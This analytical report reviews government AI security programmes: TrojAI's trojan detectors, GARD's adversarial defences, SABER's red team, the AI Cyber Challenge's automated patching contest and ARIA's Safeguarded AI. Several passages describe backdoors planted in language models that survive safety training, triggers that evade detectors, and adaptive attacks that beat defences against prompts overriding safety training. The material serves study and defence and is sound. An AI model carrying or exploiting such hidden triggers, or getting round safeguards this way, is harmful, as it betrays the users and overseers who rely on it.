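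Many organisations use models that somebody else trained, and cannot see the training data. TrojAI therefore concentrated on inspecting the finished model, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The report cites research in which corrupting 0.1 per cent of a language model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of sabotage to survive later safety training.

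### GARD's defences and its shared test platform

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out 48 months of work in three phases. Several teams would develop defences, theories of why models are vulnerable, or both. A single group would build the evaluation framework, and no organisation in it could also work on the theories or defences. Every defence team had to protect models that classify still images, plus models for audio or video. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead one of the teams with Georgia Tech.

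DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack, because most existing ones stopped only the attack their designers had in mind. The most promising exception was adversarial training. Let *w* be the model's weights, *x* an input, *y* the right answer and *L* a measure of the model's error. Ordinary training chooses *w* to make the average error small. Adversarial training chooses *w* to make the average of this quantity small:

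max L(w, x + δ, y), over every change δ no larger than ε

The model thus learns from the worst small change to each example, whatever method an attacker might use to find it. But the guarantee covers only changes that meet the definition of "small". If ε limits how much any one pixel can change, training may protect the model against faint noise across the whole picture, but a sticker exceeds the limit because it changes a few pixels completely. Adversarial training was also slow, because the computer had to search for a bad change to each example.

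In December 2021 DARPA released the shared test platform, Armory. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can use it to run a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predated GARD. DARPA's *GARD* also lists a set of images for testing defences against physical patches, and a Google collection of "test dummies", each representing a common idea for a defence. GARD's manager told ExecutiveGov (2021) that the aim was to help researchers understand how their ideas work and avoid common mistakes in evaluating them.

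### Attacks adapted to the defence

The most common mistake was to test a new defence only against old attacks. Some defences, for example, hide the model from the attacker. This stops attacks that need to see the model, but an attack prepared on a similar model may still get through because the underlying weakness remains. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three co-authors examined 13 defences published at leading conferences. Most of the designers had already tried to attack their own defences, but Tramèr's team got past all 13 by adapting the attack to each one.

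A fixed test usually measures a defence's average success rate, but an attacker needs only one method that beats it. If a defence has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding each of 20 different attacks, and these chances are independent, it will withstand all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. An attacker who has studied the defence will do better still by choosing methods to suit it.

GARD's rules dealt with only part of this problem. DARPA wanted tests in which the attacker knows everything about the model, and defences had to face any attack published during the programme. But the programme used only published attacks, and developing new ones was out of scope for the teams. When a defence is new, no published attack has yet targeted it. The rules may have allowed published methods to be adapted to a new defence, but an evaluator explicitly free to invent attacks would have given a more convincing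 test.

Matt Turek of DARPA said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical alterations and added noise, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). This is the funder's own judgement, and the programme's web page gives no scores to support it. The tools may well be the more durable result, because others can use them to test defences that did not exist when GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. (The United States has since renewed its funding for adversarial robustness through AI Forge.)

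### TrojAI's hidden test models

TrojAI began work in 2020 with four teams, led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests. Between June 2020 and December 2024 it issued 19,264 models in 27 sets. About half of the models were trojaned. The early models classified images. Later ones answered questions, spotted objects, steered simulated agents, detected malware and, from April 2024, generated text.

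In a typical round, NIST trained the models and divided them into three groups. It published one group so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept a test group and a holdout group secret. For the image round of February 2021, it published 1,007 models and kept 288 in each of the secret groups. A team sent its detector to NIST, which ran it on an isolated machine without internet access and posted the score. The team could try again about 12 hours later. NIST kept the hidden models from the teams because their researchers could otherwise have examined the models by hand, and the aim was to develop detectors that work automatically.

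Even a hidden test reveals a little information each time it returns a score. A detector that ranks six clean and six trojaned models at random has a one in 924 chance of separating them perfectly, but a team that submits 100 independent random rankings has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once. The holdout group guards against this because teams cannot tune their detectors to it. When NIST checked the February 2021 round, it found some overfitting, as detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones. They did not do significantly better on the test group than on the holdout group, which suggests that teams had not been exploiting the scores.

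TrojAI's secrecy fits quite well with GARD's openness. MeriTalk reported that GARD's manager compared his approach with cryptography, where letting people attack a method has improved it. Cryptographers publish their methods and keep the keys secret. A funder can likewise publish its detectors, scoring rules and past test models, as long as the next test uses models that no team has seen.

### How the detectors worked and what they scored

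The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the detector has clean and trojaned examples to learn from. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. In an image classifier, it searches for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards the same wrong answer. If the pattern is suspiciously small, somebody may have planted it. Trigger inversion takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

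NIST at first ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which gives a detector a penalty of −ln *p* when it assigns probability *p* to the right answer. A detector that answers 50 per cent every time gets a penalty of 0.69 per model. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 if the detector was 90 per cent sure and infinite if it was certain. In August 2020 an Indiana University detector ranked models better than chance, but its average penalty was 6.19, almost nine times the penalty for answering 50 per cent throughout. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, which did not help them find trojans.

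The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in selected rounds.

| Round | Task | Hidden test models | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
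| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Steering a simulated agent | 238 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detecting Android malware | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
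| April 2024 | Generating text | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores are good, but they overstate how useful the detectors would be to a buyer. Half the models in the tests are trojaned, so a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models would be correct in nine out of ten alarms. If only one model in 1,000 were trojaned, fewer than one in 100 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

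False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some clean models contain what the report calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from the training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these shortcuts, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but it is still a false alarm for a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier is malicious.

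Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored removal attempts by multiplying the proportional fall in the attack's success rate by the share of normal accuracy that the model kept. A repair that cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and normal accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent would score 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76. SRI's best method scored at least 0.94 on an image task in 2024. But a high score does not show that a model is free of trojans, and the report treats complete removal as unsolved.

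### Did the small models predict the large ones?

The rounds on small models helped the teams and NIST develop general methods and a reliable way to run tests, but the detectors transferred much less well. When NIST ran detectors built for one image round on models from another, many did poorly, although one team's entries became more general over time. Moving from images to text required substantial new work. Later analysis found that the detectors were robust to changes in model architecture but very sensitive to details such as how long a model had been trained.

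For the official rounds, NIST accepted only trojaned models whose triggers worked reliably. An attacker may accept a less reliable trigger, because one that works 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Analysts at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute therefore tested the detectors on models with weak triggers that NIST had left out.

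In the question-answering round of August 2023, weak triggers made little difference, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. That result did not hold reliably for larger language models. When the analysts tested the four leading detectors from the April 2024 round, all with perfect scores, on language models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. The new set had only 12 models, so the exact scores mean little, but they are a strong warning against reading too much into a perfect score.

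There were other reasons to doubt those perfect scores. The official test had just 12 models, and the language-model rounds had no holdout group. NIST could not afford to train language models from scratch, so it modified public ones, which makes trojans easier to find because a detector can compare the suspect model with the original. The three language-model rounds together supplied 194 models, or 1 per cent of the programme's total.

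One winning detector, BAIT, averaged 0.98 in a wider test on 125 language models. It looks for a fixed piece of text that the attacker wants the model to produce, so it would probably struggle with a trojan that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

TrojAI tested models with up to 9 billion weights, but not larger leading models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. The final report says that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large models because there are too many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. It also reviews experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove planted behaviour, and in which training against attacks sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better. The detection scores in the table are therefore past results, not a guide to how well detection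 works on today's large models.

Defences against altered inputs have done no better on language models, where the attacker writes text that gets the model to ignore its safety training or its user's instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported adapting their attacks to 12 recent defences and beating most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Tramèr's result five years earlier was much the same.

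TrojAI changed its tests as the teams improved. NIST published fewer example models, in some rounds only one clean and one trojaned. While preparing the Android round, the evaluators tried existing detection methods on their own models. The best of these scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one type of trigger. SRI nevertheless reached 0.99 in that round, so a test that is hard for one detector may be easy for another. The tests would be stronger if the programme paid a red team to study the leading detectors and train new trojans to evade them, much as the HACMS red team studied its aircraft. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI did only limited work on advanced attacks, and they leave adaptive triggers to future research.

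### SABER takes the tests into the field

A military vehicle may still work even if its machine-learning model fails in a laboratory, because the vehicle may combine several cameras, view a target from many angles or have a human operator who notices the mistake. It may also have weaknesses that appear only when its parts work together. On 29 January 2025, DARPA announced a programme to investigate this, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*).

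SABER funds attackers rather than defenders. It mainly aims to produce a model red team that can assess autonomous ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions, along with tools and a process the Defense Department can keep using. According to DARPA, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says nobody has a well-developed way to test the AI systems already in military use. DARPA told applicants in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that contractors from several parts of the programme would form the red team. They would learn about the vehicles once DARPA had launched the programme and the exercises were ready.

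Proposals were due in May 2025, but DARPA's *SABER* still describes the red team as something the programme aims to build, and reports no test results. It says the team will assess systems the military could deploy within one to three years. If that period is counted from the 2025 call, findings much after 2028 would come too late to influence the decision to deploy those systems.

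## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025: finding and patching flaws in open-source software

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest between computer systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Unlike the 2016 contest, AIxCC used real projects such as the file-transfer tool curl, and teams could use large language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws for the final, and the seven competing systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. The systems also found flaws that were already in the projects.

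### Seven finalists and 63 planted flaws

Forty-two teams entered. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company that came second in the final.

The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025. It lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The systems worked on 48 scored projects, which the organisers made from 24 open-source code bases. The smallest code base had 16,000 lines and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. Forty of the planted flaws were in C code and 23 in Java.

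The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. For one task, they added an invented protocol named "totallyfineprotocl" (sic) to curl and put a flaw in it. Curl's lead developer called the flaw "rather crude" in *AIxCC curl details* (2025).

In 16 of the projects, a system had to search the whole code base. In the other 32, it looked only for flaws that a particular change had introduced or exposed. Each project came with harnesses, small programs that each feed data to one part of the project. To show that it had found a flaw, a system submitted an input that reliably crashed a harness. DARPA again called this a proof of vulnerability, although a crash alone would not have counted in the 2016 final.

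### What changed after the semifinal

In the semifinal, each system had four hours, three moderately powerful computers and $100 of model credits for each project, according to *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* by Theori, a team of researchers in the United States and South Korea that later finished third. Zhang and colleagues identify two faults in the semifinal that the organisers corrected for the final. First, a patch earned points only if the same system had also proved the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. The final accepted patches without a proof and tested them against every team's proofs. Second, preparing each project separately took a lot of engineering, so the final used the common set-up of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

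DARPA's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide v3* (2024) barred custom language models from the semifinal and included a diversity multiplier in the scoring formula. The final allowed custom models that the organisers could reproduce, and dropped the multiplier. DARPA also held three unscored rounds between April and June 2025 so that teams could test their systems under realistic conditions.

The teams together found 37 per cent of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86 per cent in the final, and the share they patched rose from 25 to 68 per cent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). (DARPA calls the 68 per cent a share of the flaws identified, but the 43 flaws patched in the final were 68 per cent of the 63 planted and 80 per cent of the 54 found.) In the semifinal the systems produced 11 different patches for C projects and only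 four for Java, but in the final they did about equally well in both languages. Budgets, time limits and tasks also changed between the rounds, so the increase does not show exactly how much the systems improved.

### How a system earned points

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The organisers weighted patches more heavily because a fix saves a developer more work than evidence of a bug. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline, because DARPA multiplied them by

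0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A patch submitted with three-quarters of the time left therefore earned 6 × 0.875, or 5.25 points.

A system could also submit a "bundle" that paired a proof with the patch for the same flaw. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its two parts, and an incorrect one lost the same amount. A system that immediately proved, patched and correctly paired a flaw earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. If it paired a good proof with a good patch for a different flaw, it earned only 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. Systems could earn smaller rewards for judging 13 alerts of the kind that automatic code checkers produce, five of which were false.

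To earn points, a patch had to pass the project's functional tests and stop every crash that any team or challenge author had produced for the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explained that this rule rewarded patches that fixed the root cause over those that merely blocked one input. The rule also gave each team a reason to look for inputs that defeated its rivals' patches. DARPA banned what it called "Superman defenses". Its example was deleting every instruction that releases memory to "fix" a program that releases the same piece of memory twice.

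DARPA then multiplied a system's total on each project by an accuracy factor. If *r* is the share of its counted submissions on that project that were accurate, the factor was

1 − (1 − r)^4

| Accurate share of submissions | Accuracy factor | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.94 | 6% |
| 40% | 0.87 | 13% |
| 20% | 0.59 | 41% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 66% |

The scoring rule penalised occasional wrong guesses lightly but long runs of them heavily. Suppose a system has earned 12 points on a project from one proof, one patch and one bundle, all accurate. If it then submits one wrong patch, its accuracy falls to 75 per cent but it loses only 0.05 points, so a patch with even a 2 per cent chance of being right would be worth submitting. If it instead submits twelve wrong patches, its accuracy falls to 20 per cent and it loses 4.9 points.

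Surplus patches counted against accuracy, but duplicate proofs and patches that failed the functional tests did not. The failed patches were exempt because developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test.

### How Theori lost second place

The results in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the prizes from DARPA. The final scores also include points for bundles and judgements of alerts, and already reflect the penalty.

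| Team | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Accuracy penalty | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | −0.4 | 392.8 | $4m |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | −0.6 | 219.4 | $3m |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 | $1.5m |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | −13.5 | 153.7 | |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 | |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | −0.3 | 105.0 | |
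| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | −1.1 | 9.6 | |

Without penalties for inaccurate submissions, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. Instead it finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which halved its prize. Only 62 per cent of Theori's proofs and 32 per cent of its patches were accurate, mainly because it sent bursts of invalid submissions on a few projects. Fuzzing Brain was penalised almost as heavily for similar reasons but would have come fourth anyway.

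The penalty hurt Theori's score badly, but it seems fair. A maintainer who received two bad patches for every good one would probably soon stop reading them. If anything, the rule was lenient, because a system that was wrong half the time lost only 6 per cent of its points.

### Different mixtures of fuzzing and language models

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Its system, Atlantis, ran many methods side by side and kept any that found something the others missed. Several flaw-finding modules shared promising inputs, and eight patching agents (programs in which a language model chooses its own steps) used different strategies. Atlantis accepted the first patch that passed its checks. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes Atlantis as the only system known to use its own fine-tuned model, which was based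 on Meta's Llama.

Trail of Bits took a more economical approach with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a mid-range model would be good enough if they broke the problem down well. One agent diagnosed the flaw, another planned the repair, a third wrote the patch, and a fourth analysed failures.

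Theori's RoboDuck gave the language model more freedom. It compiled a list of suspected flaws and had agents investigate, prove and patch them. RoboDuck could also patch a suspected flaw it had not proved, which can help when a flaw is easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. Because such patches are riskier, RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes before submitting one.

The other teams' methods varied just as much. Fuzzing Brain had a language model write more than 90 per cent of its code and ran 23 strategies. Shellphish, which had also reached the 2016 final, coordinated 53 components. The team called 42-b3yond-6ug relied mostly on conventional fuzzing and came second in points for proofs. Competition of this kind is useful to a funder because it tests different methods, but the teams shared a dependency on Anthropic and OpenAI, which received about 94 per cent of their spending on language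 models.

### Why the winner was so far ahead

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases of the final. Buttercup and RoboDuck kept up at first, but their scores levelled off after the third and fourth phases, probably because of a Wireshark task whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a submission bug. Even Atlantis failed silently on every task based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

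Team Atlanta also described balancing innovation with stability as its greatest challenge. But the explanation for Buttercup and RoboDuck is an informed guess, because teams uploaded only selected records of their systems' activity. Running Buttercup again with more disk space would test it better. Atlantis also used 87 per cent of its computing budget and 59 per cent of its model credits, while five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their credits. Stability explains some of that difference, since a crashed system uses little of either.

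Zhang and colleagues tried three standard techniques on the contest's flaws: running many fuzzers in parallel, one of Team Atlanta's simpler patching agents, and Anthropic's general coding tool Claude Code. They judged about half of the planted flaws solvable with such methods. A reliable system that found, fixed and correctly paired 31 flaws would have scored 279 points if it had submitted everything halfway through the time allowed, easily enough for second place. If it had submitted everything at the deadline, it would have scored 186 points and come fourth.

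That calculation is probably generous to the standard tools, because the half of the flaws they can find might not be the same half they can fix. They also worked under laboratory conditions. The two patching tools could fix nine flaws there that no system in the contest fixed, but the contest systems had to handle dozens of tasks at once. In one case, Atlantis had allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and compiling Wireshark took most of that time.

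Language models improved on what fuzzing could do alone. The contest systems found 22 flaws that parallel fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks about a particular code change, which narrowed the search. Some of these flaws needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which random alterations almost never produce. A language model can work out the format by reading the code. Language models did badly on two curl flaws that required exact cryptographic calculations, and nobody found either flaw.

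Ten of the paper's 21 authors, including the one who directed the research, come from Team Atlanta. Six come from the organiser Kudu Dynamics and five from two other finalists. A gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the research. The authors therefore had an interest in concluding that the winner had best balanced research, engineering and strategy. They did report Atlantis's failures and share drafts with all seven teams, three of which confirmed the descriptions of the systems. I trust the scores and crash reports more than the explanations for them, which an independent group should test.

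### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can stop a crash and pass every automatic test but still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found examples when they tested Claude Code and the simpler patching agent on the contest's flaws. One patch put an arbitrary limit on a loop instead of correcting the error that made it run forever. Another stopped a crash in an image library but made some edges the wrong colour. A third removed an instruction that released memory, so the program would gradually use up more of it.

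Zhang and colleagues counted 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits' as wrong, and these were two of the more accurate teams. The general tools did worse. Among patches that passed all automatic checks, manual review found mistakes in 38 per cent of Claude Code's and 46 per cent of the simpler agent's. Shellphish's patches were all accurate, but the team filtered them strictly, including by fuzzing the repaired program for five minutes, and earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's points for patches.

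The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the repaired program, or have a language model review earlier failures. These methods take few resources compared with a maintainer's time, but none can establish what the program should do in cases its tests don't cover, which is the same specification problem that HACMS faced.

### Eighteen real flaws, or 25, or 27

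DARPA announced on 8 August 2025 that the systems had also found 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 across ten projects, while the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) reports 27 confirmed issues. These flaws were zero-days, meaning that the maintainers did not yet know of them, though the maintainers found and fixed one at about the same time as the systems found it.

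The counts of 18, 25 and 27 flaws probably differ mostly because of timing. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* marked its count of 18 as awaiting further information until disclosure was complete. Ada Logics, a security firm chosen by a nonprofit, then checked the list of possible flaws and confirmed 27 after several rounds of testing. The gap between 25 and 27 may come from different counting methods, since two crashes can share a cause or have separate ones. No official account reconciles the three figures, so "about 25" is a reasonable summary. Each of the seven teams found at least one flaw.

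DARPA also gave an average cost of $152 per competition task, which Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* presented as the price of a fix. According to the slides, a task is any success, including a proof or a correct judgement of an alert. Total spending was $359,000, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. That is more than the teams could have achieved if all seven had proved, patched and paired every known flaw and judged every alert. The count therefore appears to include repeated proofs of the same flaw, of which Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200. Dividing total spending by the 43 planted flaws patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, but this overstates the cost of using a single system because the total covers seven systems working on the same flaws.

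### From contest entries to usable tools

DARPA planned from the start for the systems to be put to use after the competition. An OpenSSF employee wrote in a post on Openwall (2024) that teams had to release their systems under an open-source licence to accept prize money or enter the final. Four teams published their code on the day DARPA announced the winner, and DARPA said the other three would follow within weeks. According to Team Atlanta's report *ATLANTIS* (2025), finalists could also get help turning their systems into commercial products.

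DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million for teams that integrate their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. They pay it in stages, as infrastructure organisations measurably adopt the tools. These stages resemble the phase gates of an ordinary programme, but payment depends on use rather than laboratory performance.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that, even with their code published, all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. They built a free framework, OSS-CRS, that lets people run and combine the systems' methods on their own computers within a set budget. After moving Atlantis to it, they found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects. Chin's group is mostly at Georgia Tech and overlaps with Team Atlanta, so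 their results do not yet show that outsiders find the framework easy to use.

Since the contest, FuzzingBrain has run its system on a wider range of software. Its *Impact at a Glance* lists 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them, and 36 now have fixes in the official code. These are the team's own figures, and maintainers may have written some of the fixes themselves rather than accepting the system's patches. Even so, fixes in the official code are much better evidence of transition to practical use than published source code or a contest score.

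The contest also produced material for research. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* used some of its Java tasks to compare patching system designs. Each task includes the project's code, a working proof of the vulnerability, and tests of normal behaviour, which would be expensive for a university group to assemble. According to daily.dev, OpenSSF has formed a special interest group to host and develop the contest's systems.

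DARPA could have avoided some of the delay by requiring each system to run on an ordinary computer before the final payment. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with small budgets, since most maintainers cannot spend hundreds of dollars on each task. Either change would have made the contest harder, and DARPA might have learned less about what is possible with large budgets.

### Help for attackers

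Anyone can download the systems, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt them to produce working attacks automatically. They reply that the systems also repair flaws, and that defenders with such tools can fix a flaw before someone exploits it.

The scoring rules support this reply to some extent. A patch was worth three times as many points as a proof, which gave teams good reason to work on repair. Turning a crash into a working attack also usually takes further skill. But a patch protects people only after they install it. A system that analyses code changes well could also work out the original flaw from a published security fix and help somebody attack computers that still run the old version. A company also has to protect all the software it depends on, because an attacker may need a flaw in only one neglected project.

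I think DARPA was right to publish the systems, because well-funded attackers could build similar tools themselves and most maintainers could not. But the systems depended on contest infrastructure, which slowed everybody down. It may have slowed maintainers more than well-funded attackers, who can afford engineers to rebuild a system. It would have been better to give maintainers six months of early access before publication, with help running the systems.

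### Stronger general models

Another objection is that the contest's specialised systems soon became obsolete. General models became much better at finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, and Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. If a general model can do most of this work with little extra software, the seven finalists may have spent a year building systems that are no longer needed. DARPA paid the finalists $14 million before the final and $8.5 million in prizes afterwards.

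Zhang and colleagues reply that the two kinds of progress complement each other. Language models still produce false claims and inconsistent answers to the same question, so a fuzzer or test that confirms each claim is useful. They also expect stronger models to make future systems simpler. Since the contest systems already call commercial models, a team can replace an old model with a new one and keep the parts that check its output.

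This argument is convincing about checking but less so about the other parts of the contest systems. Many of those parts break problems into pieces small enough for the models of 2025, and a better model may not need that help. Claude Code could already fix 33 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions, although the contest systems between them repaired 16 that neither it nor the simpler agent could. A fair comparison would give a current model and an updated contest system the same budget and a new set of flaws, because a model trained after the old set was released may have seen the answers.

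The rapid progress also affects what a public funder should buy, because companies have strong commercial reasons to improve general models but weaker reasons to publish test sets, check each other's patches or help small projects install tools. The contest did little to encourage free alternatives to commercial models. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only one used them in the final, because commercial models were a safer way to get a high score.

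### More flaws than fixes

The systems were better at finding flaws than at patching them, especially when the flaws were real. They patched 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found, but only 12 of the 25 real ones. DARPA's earlier count listed 11 patches for real flaws in Java and none for the six real flaws in C. Fuzzing Brain's later record is better, but 26 of the 62 flaws it found do not yet have a fix in the official code.

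Someone also has to check each report before a maintainer sees it. Ada Logics reproduced every contest flaw it reported. The people handling disclosure then contacted each project privately and kept the details secret until the maintainers released a fix or, usually, 90 days had passed. Disclosure began soon after the final in August 2025 and was still going on when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026. This process is slow for about 25 flaws and would be very hard to keep up if every company ran such systems every night.

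Automatic screening was not good enough to replace those people. Eight of the contest's 13 alerts were genuine, so a system that marked every alert as genuine would have been right eight times. Shellphish's system was right nine times, and 42-b3yond-6ug's was right ten times. Atlantis, which answered only when it had a matching proof, still accepted two false alerts.

More accurate patches would not, on their own, save maintainers much reviewing time. Suppose a project receives 100 patches, of which 20 are wrong, and each takes half an hour to review, for a total of 50 hours. If a better system reduces the number of wrong patches to five, maintainers must still review all 100, because they do not know which five are wrong. They save time only once they trust the system enough to check some patches less carefully, or the system supplies evidence that makes checking quicker. DARPA offered the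 $1.4 million for integration to the competing teams, so it will reduce maintainers' workload only if the teams use it to take over some of the reviewing.

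## Safeguarded AI: a British programme cut in part and redirected, from 2024

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million ARIA programme on using AI to build systems with mathematical proofs of their safety. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. General models caught up with the AI Cyber Challenge's specialised systems after the contest ended, but ARIA faced the same problem halfway through its programme. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for a machine-learning team because it expected commercial models to gain the same abilities anyway. In 2026 it also dropped a planned round of work on physical systems such as power grids and opened a £20 million funding call for secure software.

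### A model, a specification and a proof

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper". Experts would write a mathematical model of the setting where an AI system would work, and a specification of what must not happen there. The AI system would then propose a way to control the setting, together with a proof certificate, which is an argument that the proposal meets the specification in that model. A computer could check this argument quickly, and if the check failed, nobody would use the proposal.

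The HACMS proofs showed that software always behaved in a certain way. ARIA also wants specifications about probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose that an AI system orders medicine for a warehouse with 10 crates in stock. In the model, its ordering rule makes the stock *x* rise by one crate a day with probability 0.6 and fall by one with probability 0.4. The specification allows at most a 2 per cent chance of ever running out. As its certificate, the AI system submits the function

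V(x) = (2/3)^x

A checker has to confirm only a few facts. V is never negative, and it equals 1 when the warehouse is empty. Its expected value tomorrow is the same as its value today, because

0.6 × (2/3)^(x + 1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x − 1) = (2/3)^x

For any function that meets these conditions, the chance of ever running out is at most the function's starting value. Here that value is (2/3)^10, or 1.7 per cent, so the ordering rule passes. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Mathematicians call these functions supermartingales (V may also fall on average). ARIA funds a project led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham that develops certificates of this kind.

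### When the model is wrong

If the true chance of a rise were 0.5, the warehouse would certainly run out eventually, but the certificate would still pass. ARIA's theory teams are therefore working on models that allow for ignorance as well as chance. The warehouse model might give only a range for the chance of a rise, say 0.55 to 0.65, and the AI system would have to prove its claim for the worst case. Ten crates would then leave a 13 per cent chance of running out, and the warehouse would need 20 to get below 2 per cent. If the range included 0.5, no amount of stock would be enough.

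This is much worse in an open-ended setting, such as an AI assistant answering questions from millions of people. Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and nobody has a model of that with usefully narrow ranges. "Nobody comes to harm" also has no agreed mathematical definition. A model detailed enough to be realistic might be too complicated for people to check, in which case they would have to trust whoever wrote it, possibly another AI system.

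One reply is that many valuable settings are not open-ended. Engineers already have good models of power grids, and they can add a monitor that compares the model with the grid's actual behaviour and a simple backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. Another reply is that people can prove something useful about an AI agent without modelling the world around it. ARIA suggests giving an agent capabilities, like those in the seL4 microkernel, only for the files and tools it needs. A proof could then show that an attacker who hijacks the agent gains access to nothing else, although it could not show that the agent uses its permitted tools well.

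These replies defend a narrower programme than the original. They make a good case for proofs about grids and access rights, but they do not explain how a gatekeeper could certify that a general assistant is safe.

### Three technical areas

| Part of the 2024 plan | What ARIA funded or planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages, software and interfaces for models and proofs, and research on governance | 22 theory projects, plus teams for the other parts | Renamed Tooling and enlarged with the £18m from machine learning |
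| Machine learning | Up to five teams to write proposals, then one £18m award | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Nine teams in a first phase, then a second phase | Second phase cancelled in 2026 and replaced by the cybersecurity call |

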